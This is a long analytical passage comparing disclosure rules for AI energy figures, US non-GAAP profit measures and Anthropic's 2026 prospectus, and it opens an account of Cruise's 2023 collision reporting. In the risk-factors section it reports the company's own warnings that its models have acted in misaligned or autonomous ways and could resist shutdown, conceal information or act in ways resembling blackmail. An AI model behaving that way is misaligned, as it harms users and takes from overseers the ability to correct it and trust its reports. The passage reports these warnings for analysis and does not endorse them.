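The 0.20 figure may be reasonable for comparing how efficiently two models use their chips. For the electricity the service needs, 0.40 is the right one because it includes idle servers and cooling, which the company wouldn't run if nobody sent prompts. A company that published 0.20 as the energy required to use its product would be leaving out half of that energy.

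The choice of average can matter even more. Suppose nine short prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and one long research task uses 8.2. The median is 0.2, but the mean is 1.0. Multiplying the median by a million prompts with the same mix would give 200 kilowatt-hours, when the true total is 1,000. The median fairly describes a typical request, but it can stay flat while a few demanding tasks increase total electricity use.

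Another developer's per-prompt figure can therefore be compared with Google's only if the developer also says whether it covers whole servers, idle capacity and the building, whether it is a median or a mean, and whether it includes images or long reasoning tasks. Without these details, a rival's figure of 0.3 watt-hours could come from a service that is more efficient than Google's, at 0.24 watt-hours, or much less efficient.

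The EU form would not help an official check any of these numbers. Suppose a developer documents 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for generating 100,000 tokens, which is 10¹⁵ operations for a 500-token answer. At a trillion operations per joule, the answer takes 1,000 joules, or 0.28 watt-hours. At half that efficiency, it takes 0.56 watt-hours. The form covers which hardware the developer used but not how efficiently it ran in service. To estimate the total for all users, the official would also need the number of requests. Ebert and colleagues propose requiring the companies that deploy models to disclose this number, perhaps as monthly totals.

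### The 2026 consultation

In April 2026 the Commission began surveying industry on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI. The survey was part of a wider study and ran until 10 May, according to *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026). The Commission asked what data companies could obtain on computing operations, power draw, electricity use, hardware, location and data-centre overhead. Unlike the Code's form, the survey covered electricity for both training and inference.

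The answers are meant to support a measurement framework for the AI Act and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the AI Office will publish an aggregated summary of the results without quoting respondents directly. Readers could learn which data are hard for companies to obtain, but probably not which companies said so.

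Official standards are being developed separately and more slowly. The Commission has asked for standards on the energy efficiency of AI, but *Energy and resource efficiency*, an undated guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the standards bodies have not delivered them and that the detailed documentation requirements therefore remain undefined. The Commission's first progress report on such standards, which may recommend binding measures, isn't due until August 2028, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*.

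Measurement is probably a smaller obstacle than Orssich's remark suggested. Ebert and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which 66% of data centres could track power use at least for each rack of servers, and about a third could track it for individual servers. They assume that large developers train their models at some of the better-equipped sites. They propose measuring energy at the server level and reporting each site's PUE beside it. For the hypothetical prompt, the developer would report 0.32 watt-hours and a PUE of 1.25. A reader could then assess the model and the building separately, or multiply the two figures to get the total of 0.40 watt-hours.

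### A label for data centres

The EU has moved faster on data centres than on AI models. In September 2026, the Commission adopted a rating scheme for data centres, which the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to oppose. A database will generate each data centre's label every year from figures that operators already have to file, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. They will rate power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water efficiency, and operators must provide the labels to anyone who asks.

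The database calculates the rating directly from the filing, so an operator cannot use one method for the regulator and a more favorable one for the label. This is close to a rule that reported and published figures must come from the same calculation, but the scheme, as InfoCom describes it, does not stop an operator from also advertising a different figure.

The label will leave out a site's total electricity use, and most other data on individual sites will stay confidential. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, has challenged this kind of secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The group has a point, because a ratio does not measure size. A huge data centre with a PUE of 1.2 will earn a better energy rating than a small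 one with a PUE of 1.5, even if it uses a hundred times as much electricity.

A database can't rate sites that don't file. The European Commission found that only 36% of sites in the EU disclose the required data, according to DCNews' *UE pune presiune pe giganții tehnologici să se alinieze politicilor ecologiste*, which cites Politico.

### What a common method would make possible

Even without a common method for calculating AI energy use, the EU could require each developer to calculate its published figures the same way as the ones it documents for regulators. Developers that use the Code's form already describe how they calculate training energy. Under such a rule, a company that documented 11,400 megawatt-hours for training a model could no longer advertise 7,200. But a rival could count less of its energy use in both figures and look more efficient for the same amount of work.

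A common method would remove that advantage. It would have to specify which equipment counts, how to share out idle capacity, whether training includes fine-tuning and failed runs, and which mix of prompts a per-prompt average represents. The EU would then need to require developers to report the energy used for inference to regulators and to use the official method for any energy figures they publish. A measurement framework would not automatically impose either requirement. Under a voluntary label, for example, a developer might still be free to publish a per-prompt figure calculated by its own method instead.

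As with safety tests, a fixed method for measuring energy use could go out of date. A standard prompt based on short chatbot questions would be a poor guide to the energy used by agents that work for hours.

Developers can currently choose whether to publish a per-prompt energy figure and which energy use to include in it. Annex XI does not require them to explain how a published figure relates to what they have documented. General law on misleading commercial practices still applies, but a regulator relying on it would have to show that consumers had understood "energy per prompt" to include more than the energy used by the chips.

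## Regulation G and company-defined financial figures

US public companies have less freedom in publishing profit figures than AI developers in the EU have in publishing energy figures. Under Regulation G, a federal rule in force since March 2003, a company may publish a profit figure it defined itself only if it also gives the nearest official figure and shows the steps between the two. Researchers have since measured how companies responded to the rule.

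### "Pro forma" profits

US companies prepare their official accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). In the late 1990s, more and more of them publicized a second figure, often called "pro forma" earnings, which left out costs that managers considered unusual. Regulators call such a figure a *non-GAAP measure*.

Leaving out costs can help investors, because the cost of closing a factory this year is a poor guide to next year's profit. *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) cites research showing that these adjusted figures were, on average, more relevant to a company's value than GAAP earnings. But it also cites evidence that many excluded costs recurred in later quarters, and that managers used exclusions to reach profit targets.

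The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, responded in December 2001 by reminding companies that the laws against fraud apply to pro forma figures in earnings announcements, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*. A month later, the SEC brought a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over an announcement that highlighted pro forma figures. The company's shares fell that day by roughly 10% more than market movements would explain, according to Kolev and colleagues. In July 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ordered the SEC to write binding rules.

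### What Regulation G requires

The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003), the release that adopted the rule, applies it to companies that must file regular reports with the SEC and to anyone acting on their behalf. When they publish material information that includes a non-GAAP measure, they must:

- present the most directly comparable GAAP figure;
- reconcile the two figures "by schedule or other clearly understandable method", using numbers if the figures cover a past period;
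- avoid any false statement or omission of a material fact that would make the measure misleading.

The last requirement expressly covers omissions, the word that New York dropped from its frontier AI law.

An executive who mentions an adjusted profit on a call can post the GAAP figure and the reconciliation on the company's website and tell listeners where to find them. For forecasts, a company has to give only the numbers it can obtain without unreasonable effort, but it must identify the missing information and say how significant it is likely to be.

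Regulation G does not apply to a private company that has no duty to report to the SEC. Such an AI developer can announce an adjusted profit without an accompanying GAAP figure, subject to the general laws against fraud.

The SEC expected the rule to cost very little. It estimated that a junior accountant would need about half an hour per reconciliation, because every non-GAAP measure starts from a GAAP figure that the company has already calculated. Reconciling two safety scores can cost much more if it requires new test runs.

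### From a loss to a profit

Suppose a listed AI developer has a net loss of $500 million under GAAP. It reconciles this loss to its adjusted profit as follows (the example ignores tax).

| Step | Amount added back ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss under GAAP | – | −500 |
| Employees' pay in company shares | 450 | −50 |
| Gradual write-off of acquired software | 60 | 10 |
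| Restructuring costs | 40 | 50 |
| Training runs for unreleased models | 300 | 350 |

The company wants to announce a profit of $350 million. Regulation G does not require it to calculate that figure under GAAP, but it must show the $850 million difference from the GAAP figure. A reader who considers pay in shares a real cost can subtract the $450 million again and get a loss of $100 million. Unlike in the invented intrusion test, the order of the steps doesn't change the size of any step, because each one only adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

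The last line of the table would probably get the company into trouble. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff interpretations last updated in December 2022, warns that a measure may be misleading if it excludes "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses". A company that sells access to AI models will struggle to argue that the cost of training the next one is not such an expense. Labelling the exclusion clearly might not help, because the staff consider some measures so misleading that even extensive disclosure would not correct the problem. Without the last line, the adjusted profit is $50 million.

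Under the interpretations, a company may also mislead if it removes one-off losses but keeps one-off gains. If the developer's results included a $70 million gain from selling a stake in another company, removing the gain along with the restructuring costs would turn the $50 million profit into a $20 million loss. A company may also mislead if it excludes a cost this year but not a similar one last year, unless it discloses and explains the change. If the change is large, it may have to recalculate the earlier figures.

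### Stricter rules for filed documents

Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, another SEC rule, sets stricter conditions for non-GAAP measures in documents that companies formally file, such as annual reports and registration statements for new shares. Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)* reproduces the requirement that the GAAP figure appear with "equal or greater prominence". The company must also state why its managers think the measure is useful to investors.

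Item 10(e) bars a company from adjusting for a cost as "non-recurring" if a similar one arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two. According to the staff interpretations, this rule does not prevent a company from excluding such a cost, only from calling it non-recurring. The developer could still exclude its $40 million of restructuring costs if it restructured every year. Item 10(e) also bars companies from giving their own measures names that readers could confuse with GAAP terms, and from putting those measures in the official financial statements or notes.

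The SEC originally proposed that companies file their earnings announcements too, which would have made all of Item 10(e) apply to them. Commenters objected that the extra liability would lead companies to publish less. The SEC instead had companies "furnish" the announcements, which carries lighter liability. The equal-prominence requirement still applies to them. SEC staff would object to a headline that gave only the adjusted profit, or to text that called the adjusted profit a "record" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently. They would also object to a reconciliation that started with the company's own figure.

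SEC staff therefore receive both the official accounts and the announcement that most people read. Investors can also see both documents, but they cannot see the confidential internal-use summaries that AI developers file in California.

### Metrics with no official counterpart

Subscriber numbers, unit sales and other operating statistics fall outside both rules because they do not adjust a GAAP figure. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020) covers the use of such metrics in the part of a filing where managers explain the company's results. Companies usually treat run-rate revenue, which appears in Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, as an operating metric.

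A company should first check whether an existing rule, such as GAAP, governs the metric and, if so, apply that rule in full, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020). Otherwise, the SEC expects the company to define the metric clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it, according to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020). If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and the effect, where these are material.

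AI safety scores resemble the metrics covered by the 2020 guidance more than they resemble profits. Companies can reconcile their own profit figures to net income, which has an official definition, but there is no official definition of success on an intrusion test. Until one exists, a rule modelled on the 2020 guidance may be more realistic than one modelled on Regulation G. The former would make developers define their scores and disclose changes of method.

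### Comment letters and the DXC case

SEC staff usually raise problems in a *comment letter*, which asks the company to explain or change a disclosure. In one exchange quoted by JD Supra, the staff noticed that a company discussed subscriber numbers and churn (the rate at which subscribers leave) on its earnings calls but not in its filing. They asked it to add the figures or explain why it didn't need to. The company agreed to include them in future filings, with figures for earlier periods. The staff could spot the inconsistency because they had access to both the calls and the filing, and they resolved it without a lawsuit.

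Formal cases are less common. In March 2023, the SEC (2023) charged the IT services company DXC Technology with misleading investors about its non-GAAP profits between 2018 and early 2020. DXC was formed by a 2017 merger, and its adjusted profit excluded what it called "transaction, separation and integration-related" costs. According to the SEC, DXC negligently included tens of millions of dollars of other expenses in that category.

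Bloomberg Law's *DXC Technology to Pay $8m SEC Penalty for Misleading Disclosure* (2023) reports that the misclassified expenses materially inflated DXC's adjusted profit in three quarters. DXC paid $8 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It also agreed to adopt policies and controls for its non-GAAP measures, according to Wilson Sonsini.

A reconciliation does little to protect against this kind of error. Investors could see the size of the adjustment and confirm that the arithmetic was correct, but they could not see the individual expenses included under that label, so they could not tell that some did not belong there.

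### How companies responded

*The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures* (Heflin and Hsu, 2008) compared companies' behaviour before and after the 2003 rules. The sample covered 2,138 US firms from March 2000 to February 2005, according to a university summary (HKUST, 2010). After the rules took effect, companies excluded costs from their disclosed earnings somewhat less often and in smaller amounts. They also became slightly less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts with those earnings.

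Some of the lost disclosures had been useful. Companies also became less willing to exclude costs that really were temporary, and share prices responded less to the gap between earnings and forecasts. Heflin and Hsu concluded that the rules had discouraged both flattering adjustments and informative ones. A company with an honest adjustment may have decided that reporting it wasn't worth the attention it would draw.

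Kolev and colleagues looked instead at whether companies were excluding the right costs. If an excluded cost is a one-off, its size should be unrelated to the company's operating profit over the following year, but if the cost keeps returning, larger exclusions should be followed by lower profits. They tested this on 104,954 quarterly results from 7,904 firms between 1998 and 2004, using earnings figures from a database of analysts' forecasts as a stand-in for the companies' own adjusted figures.

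Before mid-2001, when the SEC began to scrutinize these measures publicly, each dollar of excluded costs predicted 55 cents of further costs over the next four quarters, compared with 24 cents afterwards. Kolev and colleagues also identified 28 firms that had often made exclusions and then stopped entirely. In the earlier period, each dollar those firms excluded had predicted $1.71 of later costs, which suggests that the scrutiny led some of the worst offenders to stop.

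The improvement is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Among the 2,126 firms with nearly complete data for the whole period, the predicted costs fell only from 29 cents to 22, and the change was not statistically significant, so some of the overall improvement may come from firms entering and leaving the sample. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also introduced other reforms at about the same time, such as requiring executives to certify their accounts, so the study cannot isolate the effect of Regulation G. However, Kolev and colleagues found no similar improvement in the 26 quarters before their study period, so a long-running trend is a less likely explanation.

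### The shift into "special items"

Kolev and colleagues then separated *special items*, which companies present as unusual or infrequent, from all other exclusions. When they used an earlier study's control variables, each dollar of other exclusions predicted $2.28 of later costs before the scrutiny began and $1.70 afterwards. Each dollar of special items predicted almost no later costs before the scrutiny and 20 cents afterwards. This deterioration in special items also appeared in their main analysis, including among the firms with nearly complete data.

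They argue that managers were moving routine costs into categories that sounded exceptional. For example, a company could put normal severance pay into a restructuring charge, or ordinary IT spending into year 2000 preparations. Firms that had cut back on other exclusions had the lowest-quality special items afterwards, as one would expect if they had moved costs from one to the other.

The listed AI developer could do the same. If SEC staff objected to its $300 million exclusion for training, it could drop that line and classify $60 million of routine severance pay and office moves as restructuring, raising the restructuring line from $40 million to $100 million. Its adjusted profit would then be $110 million instead of $50 million, and the reconciliation would still add up.

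A rule that constrains one line can therefore lead managers to use their discretion on another line that outsiders find harder to check. Safety testers have similar discretion over which runs to reject as invalid or as cheating. In the intrusion test, the unguarded model solved 48 of 200 tasks at the first attempt. If the developer decided that 12 of those solutions exploited flaws in the test and counted them as failures, the success rate would fall from 24% to 18%. A reconciliation could show the 12 reclassified runs, but readers would need the developer's criteria, and probably some of the runs themselves, to judge whether the decision was fair.

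### Adjusted profits since 2003

The drop in adjusted figures after Regulation G did not last. According to *A Rating System to Evaluate Non-GAAP Exclusion Quality*, half of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, reported non-GAAP earnings in 2003, and close to 80% did by 2020. *A Decade Later* (Ashby, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) found that growth continued until 2015 in a broader sample. The share of companies whose managers report adjusted earnings per share has since levelled off at around 43%.

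Ashby and colleagues compared 115,370 quarterly results from 2003 to 2012 with 114,270 from 2013 to 2023. The share of managers' adjusted figures that excluded recurring items rose from 68% in 2003 to 89% by the end of the period. The typical size of those exclusions grew from 6 cents per share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023. Some of this increase had causes other than evasion, because changes in accounting rules had added non-cash costs, and in 2010 the SEC staff signalled that companies could exclude some recurring items if they reconciled the figures and didn't call the items non-recurring.

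The link between excluded costs and later performance more than doubled between the two periods, meaning companies were excluding more costs that mattered for future profits. In 2016 the SEC staff tightened their interpretations and used comment letters to press companies to comply. The quality of exclusions improved noticeably but briefly, and the link has since returned to nearly its 2016 level. The timing suggests that steady enforcement matters at least as much as the text of the rule, though the study cannot rule out other causes.

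Adjusted earnings are still informative. Ashby and colleagues found that in the recent decade, adjusted earnings were between 4.4 and 9.4 times as strongly linked to future performance as the costs companies left out. Forcing companies to publish only GAAP earnings would have deprived investors of some of that information.

### Audited notes under IFRS 18

Regulation G doesn't require an auditor to check the adjusted figure. IFRS 18, a new international accounting standard, will require auditors to check some adjusted figures in annual accounts for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027. It applies to companies that report under International Financial Reporting Standards, as most large listed companies in Europe do, but not to US companies that use GAAP.

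The standard covers *management-defined performance measures*. These are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications outside its accounts to convey its managers' view of how the business as a whole performed. The company must gather these measures in a single note to its accounts, reconcile each one to the closest subtotal that the standards define, and show the tax effect of each adjustment. It must also explain how it calculates each measure and the reason for any change.

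Item 10(e) prohibits a company from putting its own measures in certain places, including the notes to its financial statements. The SEC's 2003 release makes an exception for foreign companies whose own accounting standard-setter requires or expressly permits the measure.

IFRS 18 covers company-defined measures only if they are subtotals of income and expenses. This leaves out many numbers that companies advertise, including run-rate revenue (revenue alone is not a subtotal), cash-flow measures and subscriber numbers. A company also does not have to report a measure that its executives mention only in speech or on social media.

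Auditors could catch some errors like DXC's, because they can ask for the invoices behind an "integration" cost. But they would check whether the company followed its own definition, not whether another definition would serve investors better. The special items that Kolev and colleagues studied already appeared in audited or reviewed accounts, and routine costs apparently ended up in those items anyway. One reason may be that auditors are less likely to insist on correcting an error that only moves a cost from one line to another without changing the final profit.

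## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus

As a private company, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could announce its revenue however it liked. To sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to file a registration statement with the SEC on Form S-1 and accept legal liability for the contents. The main part of the form is the *prospectus*, the document investors read. It covers three matters on which Anthropic had already published its own figures or ratings: its revenue, the share of its code that Claude writes, and how its models behave.

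### From confidential draft to listing

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 per share on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

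Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC. It revised the draft five times before filing publicly on 26 October. It added third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range on 10 November.

The drafts did not stay confidential. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a company must publicly file its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its *road show*, the round of meetings where it promotes the shares. Anyone can therefore read the same versions the regulator received and see what the company changed.

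National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) compares versions of the prospectus and shows that Anthropic left a table of contractual obligations blank in all five revisions and the October filing, even as it reworked the table's categories. On 2 November the company gave a total of $895.4 billion, which excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. Until then, outsiders had to add up individual contracts. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), The New York Times reached a total of up to $807 billion over the coming decade.

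The SEC does not vouch for any of these figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The main deterrent to misstatement is liability, because investors who bought the shares can sue the company over a materially false statement or omission in the registration statement without proving intent to deceive. They would usually have to prove intent or recklessness to win a suit over a private company's announcement.

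### Run-rate revenue

In May, Anthropic announced that its run-rate revenue had "crossed $47 billion earlier this month". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained that companies typically calculate such figures by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. He also cited a different formula that Reuters Breakingviews had obtained from an unnamed source, in which Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees.

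The definition in the prospectus matches that formula, so Anthropic does not appear to have changed its method for the regulator. The choice of formula affects the result. If all sales came from usage and customers spent $129 million every day, Anthropic's formula would give $47 billion at any time of year, but multiplying the latest month by 12 would give about $43 billion after February and $48 billion after March.

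Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Four times that is $46.2 billion, slightly less than the run rate Anthropic announced in May. Both figures can be right because the quarter covers 91 days and the run rate is based on only 28 days.

Growth alone does not explain the gap. The 28 days ended in May, with much of the quarter still to come, and a growing company should have earned more in the later weeks. At a steady $47 billion a year, the company would have brought in $11.75 billion over the quarter, about $0.2 billion more than it did.

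A slow start to April would reconcile the two figures. Suppose Anthropic crossed $47 billion on 10 May, which means the 28 days began on 13 April, and suppose that sales were running at $30 billion a year before that. The quarter could then have gone as follows:

- 1 to 12 April, at $30 billion a year: $0.99 billion;
- 13 April to 10 May, at $47 billion a year: $3.62 billion;
- 11 May to 30 June, at $49.6 billion a year: $6.95 billion.

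These add up to $11.56 billion. The $30 billion is a guess, but a reasonable one given how fast sales grew in the first quarter. Alternatively, some fees in the run rate may never become revenue under official accounting rules, for example because of refunds or credits. Quarterly accounts cannot show which explanation is correct.

The same comparison is possible for the other quarters of 2026. First-quarter revenue here is the first-half total minus the second quarter.

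| Quarter | Filed revenue | Multiplied by four | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | About $9 billion just before the quarter began |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | Over $47 billion in May |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | Over $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September |

*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives the $9 billion figure for the end of 2025. Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion of revenue that year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Both figures are plausible because most of the year's sales came late. The filed totals and growth rates imply quarterly revenue of roughly $0.4 billion, $0.8 billion, $1.4 billion and $2.0 billion. Multiplying the last quarter by four gives about $8.2 billion, and sales were probably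 higher in December than in October.

As a forecast for 2026, $9 billion would have been far too low, since Anthropic earned more than that in the second quarter alone. A forecast made this way could just as easily be too high. Most customers pay by usage and can cut back quickly, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reports.

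Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that an estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI developers who train their models on Claude's answers. If the share was the same in October, the annual run rate at the end of that month included $4 billion to $6 billion from customers Anthropic could be expected to cut off.

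That October run rate was blank in the first two public versions. Anthropic filled it in on 10 November as about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. The accounts in the prospectus stop at 30 September. National Law Review had warned that two revenue figures with different dates and methods could mislead investors unless Anthropic explained the difference. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $13 billion below the October run rate, and October's growth accounts for about $10 billion of that gap.

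The rule that applies to run-rate revenue depends on how the SEC classifies it. If it is an operating metric, the SEC's 2020 guidance mainly calls for a clear definition. If it is a non-GAAP measure, as National Law Review calls it, Item 10(e) would require a reconciliation with official revenue. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so the staff's view of Anthropic's figure may become public in mid-December at the earliest.

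The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* recounts an August Reuters report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic had told investors its revenue run rate was above $65 billion. Once listed, Anthropic would generally have to give everyone any material information it gave to selected investors.

Regulation G now applies to Anthropic as well, so if the company published an adjusted operating margin, it would have to show each adjustment. Before the third-quarter accounts came out, an adjusted margin of 11% for the quarter circulated in a Bloomberg report, which Zvi Mowshowitz cites in the newsletter thezvi. The accounts then showed an operating loss of $567 million, a margin of about −3%. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes part of the loss to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program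 that matches donations. Adding those charges back gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, so the 11% figure must also exclude something else.

### Code written by Claude

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. Mint reports that in the prospectus, Anthropic states that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to its codebase in September.

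The figures seem to show a rise of about ten percentage points in four months, but they may not measure the same thing. "Merged code" suggests an amount of code, such as the number of lines. "Contributions" could mean the number of separate changes. If Claude made nine changes of 50 lines each and an engineer made one of 450 lines, Claude would have written 90% of the contributions but only half of the code.

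The prospectus also states that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that code by volume, the average engineer would have written the other 10%, or 4.5 times as much per day as in 2024. That is unlikely for engineers who hand most of their coding to Claude. More probably, the 90% is a share of changes rather than lines, or Anthropic's method fails to credit Claude with some of the code it wrote.

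No accounting standard defines AI-written code, so neither Regulation G nor Item 10(e) would require Anthropic to reconcile the 80% and 90% figures. The 2020 guidance would call for a definition if managers used the figure to explain the company's results. Elsewhere in the prospectus, the main constraint is liability for materially misleading statements. An investor would struggle to show that the ten-point difference was material, but the broader claim that Claude makes Anthropic's engineers far more productive could well be.

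Outsiders cannot check either percentage, because the codebase is private and auditors examine the financial statements. They can check a related figure, revenue per employee, which Anthropic puts at $6.6 million over the past 12 months. Mowshowitz gives a headcount of about 5,300 and revenue of about $35 billion for the same period, which works out to the same figure. But revenue per employee does not show who wrote the code, since revenue can grow much faster than headcount for other reasons, including higher demand.

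SEC staff reviewing a draft prospectus can ask the company to substantiate its business claims, as National Law Review notes. Now that Anthropic is listed, they can also compare its later announcements with its filings and ask about differences. For example, if Anthropic announces that Claude writes 95% of its code, they could ask whether that means 95% of lines or 95% of changes.

### Risk factors and the system card

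A prospectus must include *risk factors*, which describe what could make the investment lose value. Mint reports that Anthropic lists 88 of them over 93 pages. In the first, Anthropic states that its models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed. It also warns that models could resist being shut down, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026).

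Yet in a system card from September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended) as "low". The rating and the risk factors can both be accurate because they differ in scope. A system card assesses one model on the evidence available at its release, while risk factors cover every model the company has sold or may sell, and any harm that could cost shareholders money.

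The gap widens as a model handles more tasks. Suppose that in one of every million tasks, a model takes a harmful step nobody requested, and customers give it 20 million tasks a day. It would misbehave about 20 times a day. Testers might still rate the risk of a catastrophe as low if none of those steps could do damage on that scale, but one leaked customer database could lead to a costly lawsuit.

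The two documents also serve different purposes. A company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus may have to pay investors if the harm occurs, but if it lists the risk, it can argue that they were warned. Adding warnings has little downside, so risk factors tend to be long and pessimistic. A system card reports test results and helps to justify releasing a model. A developer that rated the risk as high would have to explain why it released the model anyway, so it has a reason to read ambiguous results favourably.

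Warnings offer limited protection, because a statement that something "may" happen can itself mislead if it has already happened. This is probably one reason Anthropic refers to past behaviour in its first risk factor. According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A detailed warning to shareholders could also help those groups show what the company knew, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the most serious warnings general.

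Securities law prohibits Anthropic from misleading investors in the prospectus and, now that its shares are trading, in the system card. California's SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document. But no rule requires Anthropic to explain how the "low" rating fits with the first risk factor. Readers can check that risk factor against incidents the company has made public, but they cannot see all the internal evidence behind the rating.

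A passage that Anthropic added on 2 November states that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo, who explains that meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. The definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework, so the passage can be compared closely with the company's safety documents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 a week later, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If the safety documents for those models describe the threshold as distant, readers will have good reason to ask why they differ from the prospectus.

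### Do the warnings understate the danger?

Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the prospectus, treats most alignment problems as ordinary, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

The prospectus could also be read as unusually frank. Few companies begin their risk factors by admitting that their product has already taken harmful actions on its own. Kahawatungu notes that Anthropic refers to "catastrophic existential risks to humanity". According to The Indian Express, the company also discloses that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This disclosure is the best evidence of frankness, because the delay is a specific event that slowed the company and might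 worry investors. The length of the warnings is weaker evidence, because lawyers have good reason to make any company's warnings long. In a version of the prospectus described by Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the risk factors took up about 80 pages and the description of the business 48.

The two readings are partly about different dangers. Anthropic is fairly specific about misbehaviour that could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or higher costs, and much less specific about human extinction. A prospectus is meant to warn investors why these shares might do worse than others, and extinction would wipe out every investment equally. That may explain why Anthropic says so little about it, but the excuse is weaker for a company that is also legally required to consider the interests of people its conduct affects.

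The prospectus contrasts most sharply with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept embedded outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

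The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic will hold back a model until it passes the company's own safety checks, but they conflict if he meant that Anthropic will slow down while its rivals do not. Investors would find it hard to prove the pledge false, because he gave no date or test result by which to judge it.

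## Cruise's accounts of its October 2023 collision

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its statements to the press and its first two written reports to the federal road-safety agency. Prosecutors later charged Cruise over its reporting to the agency, and GM's investors sued over the public statements. The prosecutors and investors could use detailed records of what Cruise knew and when, which readers of an AI developer's system card don't have.

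### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

Most of those records come from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the review with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger services. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so the review is better evidence of what Cruise employees wrote at the time than of what officials saw. Smith (2024) adds that the lawyers represented both Cruise and GM, and that the review does not cover GM's internal discussions.

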